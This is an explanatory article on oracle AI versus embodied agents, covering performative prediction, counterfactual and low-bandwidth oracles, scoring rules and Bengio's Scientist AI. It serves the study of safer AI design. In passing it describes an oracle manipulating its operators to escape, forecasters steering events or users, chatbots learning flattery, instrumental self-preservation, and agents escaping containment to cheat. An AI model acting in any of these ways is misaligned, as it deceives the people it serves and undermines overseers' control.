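# Oracle AI and embodied agents: which is the safer design?

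## What is an oracle AI, and how does it differ from an embodied agent?

An oracle AI is an AI system that only answers questions. A person reads the answer and decides what to do with it; the system itself does not send emails, move money or steer machines. Some researchers who fear losing control of very capable AI have favoured this design because a machine that does not act seems less dangerous than one that does.

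A rival view comes from neuroscience and robotics. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that care for others can grow out of having a body that can break down permanently. They suspect that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous than a vulnerable one.

The two designs are awkward to compare because they differ in several ways at once. An embodied agent acts, has goals, has a body and has something to lose. An oracle may lack all four, but most of the AI in use today has only one or two of these properties.

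### The case for a machine that only answers

An oracle AI takes no actions of its own, so people must carry out anything it proposes. If an engineer asks one to design a bridge, it gives her a drawing. She can check the loads, show it to a colleague or throw it away before anyone decides to build. An embodied agent that builds the bridge itself removes this chance to review the design before construction.

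Some answers are also much easier to check than to find. Finding a mathematical proof may take more ingenuity than any human has, but checking it line by line is mechanical. Even an oracle that nobody trusts could be useful for such questions, since a false proof would fail the check. This advantage shrinks as checking gets harder. If an oracle forecasts how a new law will work out over twenty years, for example, the reader can do little except believe the forecast or ignore it.

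### From Oracle AI to Scientist AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "oracle AI", according to *Oracle AI*, an entry on LessWrong, the web forum where much of the early debate took place. By 2008 the idea came up often enough that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a reply to it. *Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) objected to the claim that a system which only answers questions needs no goals. Yudkowsky argued that to answer a hard question, a machine has to pick one good answer out of an enormous number of bad ones, and to do that it must choose what to find out and which methods to try. A person who glances at a watch and says "7:30" feels that no goal was involved only because they don't notice the work done by the brain, the watch and the habit of looking at it.

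Yudkowsky said that the instruction "answer questions and otherwise leave the world alone" is very hard to make precise, though he did not say that an oracle was impossible. A computer's hard drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull on everything around it, so no machine can obey a rule that forbids all side effects, and a rule that forbids only the important ones has to define "important". His argument does establish that something must push an answering system towards good answers. It is less clear that this push must be a preference about the world outside the computer, and much of the later work on oracles is an attempt to separate the two.

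Four years later, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) published the first long treatment of Oracle AI, *Thinking inside the box*. They defined an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and found that even this narrow design raises considerable difficulties. They discussed methods of physical confinement, the risk that an oracle would manipulate its operators, and which questions are safe to ask.

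In the same year Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building AI as a tool, which he thought was simpler. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, his review of a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, Karnofsky (2012) complained that the charity had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route changes the settings and looks again.

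He described the difference as one of program structure. Both kinds of system first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely results and other actions that scored well. Programmers can leave out the execution step if they can separate it from the calculation.

Karnofsky distinguished his tool from the two kinds of oracle he had read about. One was a hostile agent locked in a box. The other was an agent with a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes, which the agent tries to maximize) carefully designed to make it answer helpfully. His tool had no utility function and so, he argued, no reason to deceive anyone. People dispute whether this distinction would last in a powerful system whose users want things done.

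Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts these proposals into four "castes". *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's (2014) reading guide to the chapter, defines the main three. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts autonomously in pursuit of objectives that may be very long-range, though Grace adds that the label also covers humble cases, such as an AI that does an office job. The fourth caste, the tool, is a system whose designers did not intend it to pursue goals.

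The castes overlap. A genie commanded only to answer questions works as an oracle, and an oracle that gives step-by-step instructions does most of what a genie does. Bostrom therefore distinguished the castes by the safety measures each permits. Developers can confine an oracle thoroughly because it only needs to output text. They can only partly confine a genie, and they cannot confine a sovereign at all. Even so, he declined to rank the oracle as safest outright, because it gives great power to whoever asks the questions, while a sovereign could in principle serve no particular person or group.

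An oracle in Bostrom's sense may also have goals. If its developers reward it for accuracy over all the questions it will ever receive, it has a reason to steer people towards easy ones. Bostrom proposed loading a single question before the machine starts and having it terminate after answering. To ask another question, the operators would reset it and run it again. Grace drew a general distinction between how far a system pursues goals and how much say people keep in what it does. She imagined an "autonomous tool" that reads scientific papers all day and writes good popular books, without supervision and without aiming at any particular outcome.

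The most developed recent version is Scientist AI, a non-agentic predictor that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would take a question X and a possible answer Y and estimate the probability of Y given X, and they note that it resembles earlier oracles. They argue that dangerous agency needs three ingredients: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the range of things a system can do. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be brilliant and still have no affordances. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, reduce the affordances to reporting an estimate, and have no goals, provided that its training works as they intend.

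### What makes something an agent

At its simplest, an agent is a loop. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe it in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. At time *t* the world is in a state *sₜ*. Sensors turn this into an observation *oₜ*, which usually omits much of the state. A policy, a rule that maps observations to choices, selects an action *aₜ*, and actuators such as motors carry it out. The world moves to a new state *sₜ₊₁* with probability *P*(*sₜ₊₁* | *sₜ*, *aₜ*), and the loop repeats.

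This definition is broad enough to include a thermostat, as well as an oracle, which reads a question and prints a reply. Bengio and colleagues use "agent" more narrowly, for systems that observe and act in order to achieve goals. From here on, "agent" has this narrower meaning of a system that chooses actions according to the outcomes it expects from them. An agent need not plan explicitly. A chess program may search through thousands of continuations, or it may propose a move at once because it learned in training which moves tend to win.

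Developers today produce policies mainly by two kinds of training. In imitation learning the system learns to reproduce examples. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, sees a stretch of human writing and learns to predict the next word. In reinforcement learning the system tries things and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts it to make the expected sum of future rewards as large as possible:

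E[ *r₀* + *γr₁* + *γ²r₂* + … ]

Here *rₜ* is the reward at step *t*, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a chatbot, the reward can come from people's judgements of its replies. Imitation compares the output with an existing text, while reinforcement scores the output's effects, such as a won game or a pleased reader.

Either method can leave a system with goals that nobody specified. Reinforcement strengthens whatever behavior raises the reward, including tricks the developers did not foresee. The risk is less obvious with imitation, but Bengio and colleagues point out that the people who wrote the training texts had goals, so a model that imitates them is imitating agents.

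### What a body adds

In most computer models of an agent, the agent stands outside the world it acts on. A chess program can lose its queen, but no move on the board can impair its ability to read the position or calculate. Christov-Moore and colleagues define an embodied agent as one whose sensors, policy and actuators are part of the environment's state, so events in the environment can change them. In the notation above, the machinery that turns *oₜ* into *aₜ* is part of *sₜ*. For example, a worn joint changes the effect of a given decision, and a blow to the head may change which decisions the agent makes.

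By this definition, embodiment comes in degrees. Even an ordinary simulated learner is a little embodied, because the rewards it receives change its policy, but its senses and the actions it can take usually stay fixed. A designer can make an agent more embodied by making its vision depend on a resource it must collect, weakening its motors with use, or reducing the amount of computation it can perform when its energy runs low. Living organisms are the most embodied, since the physical world can affect every part of them.

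If events can change an agent's body, they can also ruin it. Christov-Moore and colleagues call a state terminal if no action leads out of it, and they call an agent vulnerable to the extent that damage makes such a state more likely. They don't count the "game over" of computer simulations, because the experimenter then restarts the program and the agent carries on learning. An agent is mortal in their sense only if nobody outside restores it. An agent has *bodily stakes* if damage to its body, or the body's failure, reduces its ability to keep acting. This definition applies whether or not the agent feels anything.

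### Five systems compared

Acting, having goals, having a body and having stakes are four separate properties, and real and proposed systems combine them in different ways.

| System | Does it act? | Does it have goals? | Does it have a body? | Does it have bodily stakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal predictor | No, it only reports probabilities | None, if the design succeeds | No | No |
| Chatbot trained on human approval | Only by writing replies | In part: training favours replies that people like | No | No |
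| Software agent with tools | Yes, on computers and online | Yes, the task it receives | No | No |
| Robot run by a language model | Yes, physically | Yes, the task it receives | Yes | Usually not |
| Simulated agent that must feed itself | Yes, inside the simulation | Yes, keeping up its energy | Simulated only | Yes, inside the simulation |

The ideal predictor and the chatbot both produce only text, and a casual user might call either an oracle. But while the predictor's answer depends on what is probably true, the chatbot's depends partly on what people reward, which is sometimes flattery. With a web browser and permission to run programs, the same chatbot becomes the software agent in the next row, with no change to the underlying model.

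That software agent has no body to protect, but it may still have a reason to avoid being turned off, because it can't finish its task while it is off. Staying on can therefore become an instrumental goal, one the agent pursues because it helps with other goals. Bengio and colleagues expect self-preservation to arise in AI agents mainly in this way. Having a body to protect would add to the reason that any capable agent may already have to stay on.

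Robots are the systems most easily mistaken for the embodied agents that the neuroscientists have in mind, because they have cameras, arms and batteries, and a fall can damage them. But the language model that chooses a robot's actions often runs on a computer in another building. A fall that wrecks the robot's sensors and actuators leaves the model untouched, and engineers can connect it to a new robot the next day. A robot could have real stakes if its controller were sealed inside the body, wore out along with it and had no backup copy, but few customers would want to buy such a robot.

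A simulated agent is a program whose body consists of a few numbers, one of which represents stored energy. Each movement lowers that number and food raises it. Designers typically give the agent the task of homeostasis, which means keeping internal variables such as energy close to preferred values. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe simulated agents of a related type that head straight for food when their energy is low and wander in varied ways when it is not. Although a simulated agent has no physical body, it can no longer act once its energy reaches zero. The experimenter decides whether this ends the agent permanently or whether to restart it.

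## Can a system that only answers questions still cause harm?

An oracle affects the world through the people who read its answers, and it can do harm in three ways. A user may ask for something dangerous, such as instructions for making a poison, and act on the answer. The system may have goals of its own and choose answers that serve them. Finally, an honest forecast may change the event it describes. For example, if a newspaper predicts a bread shortage, its readers may buy extra loaves and cause one. This third kind of harm requires neither a malicious user nor a system with its own goals, and much of the mathematical work on oracles concerns it.

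### Dangerous questions

An oracle without goals has no reason to refuse a request. If a user asks how to make a virus spread more easily, an accurate oracle will answer correctly. Because it has no preferences about the world, it does not plot against its users, but it also has no objection to an epidemic. Honesty does not prevent this kind of misuse, since a reliable oracle is more useful to a terrorist than an unreliable one.

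Developers can put a filter between the oracle and its users. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Scientist AI that first estimates how much releasing an answer would raise the risk of specified harms, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. Such a filter could catch the question about the virus. It would have more trouble with a request for the security flaws in a hospital's software, because the technician who repairs them and the criminal who exploits them need the same list. Anyone who controls the whole system can also remove the filter. The paper's safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse of an honest predictor, or harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

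An agent would also serve a malicious owner, and would do more of the work. With an oracle, someone still has to carry out the plan, which may stop an amateur but probably not a government with its own laboratories. An oracle's designers still have to decide who may use it, however well they solve the technical problems below.

### Answers that serve the system's own goals

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed the worst about an oracle's motives. Their hypothetical oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and gets its highest possible reward by escaping its operators' control. It chooses one output from a list. Most outputs end the session, but at least one would lead readers to release the oracle, perhaps through a trick, a bribe or a plan that looks helpful but has a hidden effect. An oracle that maximises reward would choose that output. The model assumes a motive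 to escape, so it is not evidence that a real oracle would have one. Armstrong and O'Rourke used it to test designs, because a design that is safe even for this oracle should be safe for less extreme ones.

Developers might well reward an oracle for long-term accuracy, but even that reward can cause trouble. The oracle could earn it by steering people towards easy questions or, as Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025, by making the world more predictable. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, repeats the grimmest version of this worry, that dead people are much easier to predict than living ones.

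### Forecasts that change what they predict

A bank that thinks a customer is likely to default on a loan charges her a higher interest rate, which makes it harder for her to repay. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduces its subject with this example. A prediction is *performative* if it changes the probability of what it predicts. Forecasts of traffic, crime and share prices do this to some extent, because people use them to decide what to do.

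The problem is much older than AI. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, traces it to a debate that began in the 1920s over whether public predictions of social events could be correct. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that they can be. If the probability of the event varies continuously with the published forecast, at least one forecast will still be right after publication. Often there are several such forecasts, so something has to determine which one is published.

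Perdomo and colleagues put the problem in the language of machine learning. Let *θ* stand for the settings of a predictive model. Ordinary theory assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution *D*, and it looks for the *θ* with the smallest expected error. If people act on the predictions, the distribution depends on the model, so it becomes *D*(*θ*). The expected error is then the *performative risk*:

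PR(*θ*) = E[ ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) ], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

Here *Z* is a case the model is used on after its release, and ℓ is the size of the model's error on it. Since *θ* appears in both places, a model can lower its risk by describing the world better or by changing the world so that outcomes are easier to describe.

Suppose an oracle publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run this month. If the forecast is below 0.3, depositors stay calm and the probability of a run is 0.05. If the forecast is 0.3 or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the probability is 0.99. Two forecasts, 0.05 and 0.99, are then self-consistent, meaning that they are correct once people have read them.

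A common way to grade a forecast *f* is squared error, (*f* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event has probability *p* after publication, the expected error is

(*p* − *f*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true probability. The second measures how uncertain the event is, and a forecaster can reduce it only by changing the event.

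| Published forecast | Probability of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.0700 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.2500 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

The forecast of 0.99 has by far the lowest expected error, so an oracle rewarded for accuracy after publication does best by causing the run. It can do this without lying or having any goal concerning banks, and anyone who checks the forecast against events will find it very accurate. Squared error favours whichever outcome is more nearly certain, regardless of what depositors prefer. If the probability of a run in the calm state were only 0.005, the expected error there would be about 0.005, and the same reward would favour calm.

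This result depends on how the oracle learns. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, and *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that its own release produces. Both self-consistent bank forecasts are stable, but only 0.99 is optimal. A forecaster who starts at 0.05 and refits the model each year to last year's bank runs will stay at 0.05, because refitting never compares the calm world with the panicked one.

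*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends this reassuring side of the theory to "no-regret" algorithms, whose average error over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Any such algorithm settles into a stable state, possibly a random mixture of models, and the proof makes no assumption about how people respond. But stability only means that the forecasts fit the world they helped to create. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that actively shape events while their forecasts remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. An inspector who only compares forecasts with outcomes could therefore miss the influence.

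Hudson lists four ways a predictive model could learn to steer events, even though most such models learn from records of the past, which no forecast can alter. A model might search through possible predictions and choose the one with the highest expected score. Developers or markets might keep the systems with the best records, some of which would be good because the systems' forecasts influenced events. A model trained only on history might still aim for accuracy in a setting where it has information that its forecasts affect events. Future developers might also build powerful models by some method other than the step-by-step error correction used today. These possibilities show that developers could unintentionally build a forecaster that steers events, not that existing forecasters do so.

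People seem to adapt to an AI's predictions, even bad ones. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two, while an AI predicted their choice. The AI learned nothing and made the same prediction every time. When it always predicted that people would take both boxes, they did so more often over time, and its accuracy rose significantly. When it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed about the same. This task was much simpler than a real situation such as a bank run. But the researchers point out that an observer who saw only the rising accuracy might conclude that the AI was getting better, which could matter outside the laboratory.

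### Two ways to remove the incentive

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* earns its reward only when nobody reads its answer. On a small, random fraction of occasions, a mechanism hides the answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automatic system records the hidden answer, waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. On every other occasion the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. If *F* is the quantity in question and *o* is the oracle's answer, the reward is

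*R* = *I*ₑ · *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I*ₑ is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if not. *S* is a *proper scoring rule*, a way of grading forecasts that gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports its true expectation, provided the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Squared error, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, is one such rule. The oracle maximises its reward by giving the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody sees the answer. Manipulating readers gains it nothing, since it collects no reward whenever there are readers.

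The effect of this design on the bank depends on what depositors would do without a forecast. If they are calm and the probability of a run is 0.05, the counterfactual oracle answers 0.05, and that answer remains correct after the newspapers print it. If they are already nervous and the probability is 0.4, the oracle truthfully answers 0.4. This is above the threshold of 0.3, so publishing it sets off the panic and raises the probability to 0.99. The oracle no longer has an incentive to cause a run, but its answer has caused one and is badly wrong about the probability after publication.

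Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this kind of error with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company earned a fixed amount. If investors saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to predict 6, but publishing that prediction raised the real profit to 7.8. Only a published prediction of 10.5 would have come true. During training, the network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

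A counterfactual oracle is therefore a poor guide to anything that depends on whether its answer is published, such as elections, share prices or the success of a plan that people will adopt only if the oracle recommends it. Heitzig objects that the counterfactual question starts from a false premise, because anyone who asks an oracle something intends to read the reply. The design also fails if nobody can check the hidden answer. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment when an erasure occurs. If the operators respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first may base its answer on a world in which people read the second one's reply.

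A counterfactual oracle works well for warnings and for predicting events that nobody can influence, such as an eclipse. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that defeat themselves. For example, the oracle can forecast that patients will overwhelm a hospital if its managers get no warning, and the managers can then hire more staff to prevent this. The paper also proposes a variant in which answers are erased only inside the model that the oracle uses for planning, not in the real world.

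In Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, people always read the answer, but the oracle can only choose it from a short list. The operators pick the entries so that none could do harm by itself. They might list the companies on a stock exchange and reward the oracle according to how its choice ranks after a week. The reward must depend only on that answer. If later answers also affected the reward, the oracle could spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking replies.

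An oracle that picks from a short list can still answer some questions that are hard to grade. Suppose a foundation is deciding which of fifty research projects to fund. It could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out than the random one.

The list prevents elaborate manipulation but not the bank run. Suppose the oracle may answer only "run" or "no run", and depositors react to "run" as they would to a high forecast. "Run" is then correct 99% of the time and "no run" 95% of the time, so an oracle rewarded for correct answers will answer "run", and that one word is enough to cause the run. Armstrong and O'Rourke accordingly consider the worst questions for this design to be those where giving an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely.

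### Can a better scoring rule keep an oracle honest?

In the bank example, the forecast with the best score is at least true. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that this is unusual. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is out. A scoring rule is strictly proper if, when forecasts have no influence, only the true probability gets the best expected score. For every such rule, they found situations with exactly one honest forecast in which a dishonest forecast scores better. They also showed that when people's reactions vary smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

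Even a small influence on the outcome can give a forecaster a better score for exaggerating. Suppose that raising a forecast by ten percentage points raises the real probability by two, and that the only honest forecast, meaning one that matches the probability it produces, is 87.5%. If the forecaster claims certainty instead, the real probability rises to 90%. The expected squared error falls from about 0.109 to 0.1, even though the forecast is now ten points too high, because the outcome has become more certain and this outweighs the penalty for being wrong.

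Oesterheld and colleagues showed that, for questions with two possible outcomes, a rule can avoid this as long as there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the event. Their rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as anyone likes, but they make the stakes very uneven. A human expert might lose millions of dollars for an error near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents for the same error near one-half. An AI trained on such a rule might hardly learn to predict in the range where errors carry little penalty. They also proved that any rule that achieves this accuracy must have the same defect. When there are several honest forecasts, the rule still favours either the highest or the lowest of them, so it could still favour the bank run.

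With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee near-honesty. When the forecast's influence is weak, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence. Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with five outcomes and randomly generated reactions. In the 948 that finished, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.1, where 0 would be perfect honesty. These were toy models with simple linear reactions, so the figure is weak evidence of how large the error would be for a real forecaster. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation in a simpler model, and constructed a class of rules that avoids this in that model.

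Oesterheld and colleagues suggest changing what the forecaster optimises. Developers can train it by adjusting its forecast as if the world's reaction were fixed, then observing the new reaction and adjusting again. Under suitable conditions, this process ends at an honest forecast. Where training began determines which honest forecast it reaches, so it may not be the one that would score best. Scientist AI takes a related approach, in which training never rewards a model for the effects of its answers.

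### Asking "what if" instead of "what will"

Another approach is to ask what will happen under each decision people might make. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with a forecast of Covid-19 cases. Suppose officials order social distancing if the forecast puts the probability of many cases above one-half, and distancing then prevents them. A forecast above one-half is wrong because officials act and prevent the outbreak, and any other forecast is wrong because they don't act and the outbreak occurs. But a forecaster can correctly say "many cases without distancing, few with it". A correct conditional forecast always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision it names.

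This creates a new way for the forecaster to score better by giving a false forecast. Suppose a doctor must choose between two drugs, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with 25%. If the oracle forecasts both accurately, the doctor chooses the better drug and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the oracle instead gives the better drug a 20% chance, the doctor chooses the worse one. The forecast for that drug is correct, with an expected squared error of about 0.19. Nobody tries the better drug, so nobody discovers that its forecast was false. Boeken and colleagues, who take these probabilities from earlier work on decision-making, prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot rule out such failures in general.

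One of their remedies is to grade only the part of the error that the forecaster is responsible for. This means keeping (*p* − *f*)² in the formula for squared error and dropping *p*(1 − *p*). In the bank example, both self-consistent forecasts would then have an error of zero, so the oracle would gain nothing by causing the run. But nobody knows *p*. Boeken and colleagues estimate it from several outcomes that follow the same forecast and correct for chance variation, which takes at least two outcomes for each decision that people make. A company that forecasts thousands of similar loans could do this, but a forecast about one bank in one month gives only one outcome.

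Hudson's remedy is to make two or more oracles compete. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so the final scores always add up to zero. With two oracles, steering the doctor towards the more predictable drug would raise both of their original scores equally, so neither would gain. Hudson also has the decision-maker believe the most favourable forecast for each option. If one oracle understates how well the better drug works, the other can gain points by forecasting truthfully and getting the doctor to choose that drug, while the first loses points. Hudson proves that in equilibrium the decision-maker chooses the best option and receives a truthful forecast about it. No other kind of symmetric scoring rule can guarantee this, so developers are unlikely to get these benefits unless they deliberately set up such a contest.

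Hudson tried the idea in a small simulated world with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. Models trained in the usual way became more accurate about the actions the simulated user chose but much less accurate across all actions, and the user's benefit stopped improving. Under zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy rose and the user's benefit kept improving. The theorems assume that all the oracles have the true probabilities, which Hudson hopes to relax. The experiments did include models that disagreed, and these remained honest.

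Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people, since that is the reason for consulting an oracle, but tries to remove the oracle's choice among self-consistent answers by having it report a set of probabilities. A fixed rule builds the set, starting with the probability of the event if the oracle says nothing. The rule then adds the probability that would result from announcing that number, and continues until no announcement drawn from the set would lead to a probability outside it. If the reactions never end, the rule also needs to add the values they approach. Heitzig proves that a smallest set of this kind always exists. If the forecast has no influence, the set contains only the starting probability.

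The smallest set can leave out forecasts that would prove correct. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks about her start-up's prospects, and forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true if she were told them. The smallest set contains 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9, because the starting point of 0.4 leads downwards. An alternative rule treats all three alike and returns everything from 0.1 to 0.9, which is fairer but too wide a range to help the founder much.

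For the bank with calm depositors, Heitzig's rule gives the single value 0.05, because announcing 0.05 leaves the probability of a run unchanged. For the bank with nervous depositors, the rule starts at 0.4. Announcing 0.4 would raise the probability to 0.99, and the oracle reports both numbers. The rule leaves the oracle no choice, and the answer correctly includes 0.99. But both numbers are above the threshold at which depositors panic, so if they react to the pair as they would to either number alone, publishing the answer still causes the run.

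## Can a predictor be trained to have no stake in its answers?

Special scoring rules and zero-sum contests are designed for a forecaster that aims for a high score, and are meant to make honesty the best way to get one. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues proposed intervening earlier, by training a predictor on a fixed collection of records and ensuring that no effect of its answers ever counts for or against it. They call such a predictor *disinterested*, because it would have no stake in what people do with its answers.

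The idea comes from the 2025 paper that introduced Scientist AI, in which Bengio and colleagues described a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, they suggested asking about an imagined world in which the system does not exist or affects nothing. A counterfactual oracle works in much the same way, and it gives poor answers whenever publishing the answer would change the outcome. The 2026 version of Scientist AI also predicts the effects of its own answers. The 2025 paper contains no equations, but the 2026 version comes with a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system.

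### Goals that nobody specified

Bengio and colleagues use the term *implicit agency* for goal-directed behaviour that a system's designers never specified and may not be able to detect in its answers. They attribute it to how chatbots are usually trained, in which a model learns to imitate people, whose goals include staying alive, and is then rewarded for replies that please its judges.

Training a chatbot on people's ratings can teach it to flatter them. If someone shows it a business plan with a fatal flaw, praise may earn a better rating than the truth, and training strengthens whatever earned the rating. The same pressure can lead to deception or resistance to being shut down, according to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI. On the risks of imitation, LawZero's *The Case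 for Scientist AI* cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that models trained on text about bad behaviour become more likely to behave that way.

The claim that these two pressures are the root of the problem is still only a hypothesis. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio pointed to recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. An agent that cheats to finish a task may have learned to do so from rewards for finishing tasks, which involve neither imitation nor flattery. The case for Scientist AI does not depend on the hypothesis, because Scientist AI would also be trained without rewards for results.

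### From a sentence to a probability

Suppose a financial blogger writes, "Northgate Bank cannot repay its depositors." A language model trained on this sentence would learn to produce similar ones. Scientist AI's training data would instead record that a named blogger made this claim on a given site and date, which is true even if the bank is healthy. Bengio and colleagues call this conversion *contextualization* and apply it to almost everything people write, so that "Hello!" becomes a record that someone said hello. Only direct measurements, the output of programs that have been run, and proven statements enter the data as plain facts. The predictor would therefore use a prisoner's letter begging for his life as evidence about its author, to be explained rather than copied.

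The blogger's claim itself becomes a *latent variable*, a statement that is either true or false but whose truth no record settles. The predictor must estimate its probability from the records it would help to explain, such as the blog post, the bank's denial and any measured fall in deposits. The target for this estimate is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that results from taking an initial belief and updating it on the data by the rules of probability:

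*Pₙ*(*y* | *x*) = *P₀*(*y* | *x*, *Dₙ*)

Here *y* is the statement, *x* is any context that comes with the question, and *Dₙ* is the dataset of *n* records. *P₀* is the prior, the probabilities before any data come in.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of banks like Northgate cannot repay their depositors, and that this blogger would write such a post about half of those banks and about 5% of sound ones. The post is ten times as likely if the claim is true, so it raises the odds from 1 to 49 to 10 to 49, a probability of about 17%. If the bank then publishes accounts that a sound bank would be five times as likely to publish, the probability falls to about 4%. If the blogger wrote the same thing about every bank, the post would leave the probability at 2%. If the pipeline had stored the blogger's sentence as a plain fact, the probability would have been 100% from the start.

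No computer can calculate the posterior exactly for every statement, so a neural network, *Q*, approximates it. Training reduces an error measure, *J*, which is zero only when all the network's answers match the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers, right or wrong, depend on the prior, the data and the kind of model, and never on the effects those answers would have.

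The network can answer at once, or it can use a second network, the *Explainer*, which proposes statements that bear on the question. For Northgate it might propose "the bank lost heavily on property loans". If *Q* gives this a probability of 30%, and gives the blogger's claim a probability of 11% if the losses happened and 1% if they did not, the combined estimate is

0.3 × 0.11 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.04

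Repeating this with several sets of proposals and averaging the results should give a better estimate than a quick answer, much as sketching a proof can make a mathematician more confident in a conjecture. The proposals also show a reader how the estimate was reached. When someone has made a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its proposals, so the network must assign probabilities even to claims that no one has checked with an instrument.

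Now a customer asks whether Northgate can repay its depositors. Before the 4% goes out, a layer of ordinary program code called the *scaffold* applies its filter for risky answers, the *guardrail*. For a harm *H* that the designers have named, such as a bank run, it compares the probability that *Q* gives if the system releases the answer with the probability if it stays silent:

Δ = logit *Q*(*H* | release) − logit *Q*(*H* | silence), where logit *p* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

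If Δ reaches a chosen threshold, the scaffold returns the symbol "noprediction" instead of a number. Suppose a run has a 5% probability if the system is silent. Raising this to 6% gives a Δ of about 0.19, and raising it to 20% gives about 1.56, so a threshold of 0.5 would let the first answer through and block the second. The logarithmic scale makes the check sensitive to rare disasters. An answer that raises a risk from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand gives the same Δ as one that raises a risk from 1% to about 9%.

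The comparison assumes that silence is safe. If the system normally answers questions about banks, depositors may take "noprediction" for Northgate as bad news and start queueing to withdraw their money. The guardrail would treat that panic as part of the baseline, because it measures only what an answer adds compared with silence. Bengio and colleagues accept that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

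Forecasting the bank run raises the problem of performative prediction again, because either 0.05 or 0.99 may prove accurate once published. *Q* handles this by treating its published answer as an outside event and estimating what would follow from each possible number. The scaffold then picks among the self-consistent forecasts by a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the one with the lower risk of harm. Under that rule, it would publish 0.05 for the bank. This moves the choice from the network to whoever writes the rule, which gives that person considerable power if the question is who will win an election.

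### What consequence-invariance forbids

A training process is *consequence-invariant* if it never rewards or selects a model for the effects its answers have in the world. This rule covers the error measure, how each training step adjusts the network, and the choice of which saved version to keep. It applies to predicted or hoped-for effects as well as actual ones.

| Training practice | Allowed? | Reason |
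|---|---|---|
| Human judges reward the answers they like | No | It rewards an effect on the judges |
| A forecast earns a score after publication | No | It can reward causing the event |
| Developers keep the version that forecast best after release | No | It selects for the same effects |
| Developers penalise a version whose answers led to harm | No | It gives the model a stake in outcomes, even if the outcomes are good |
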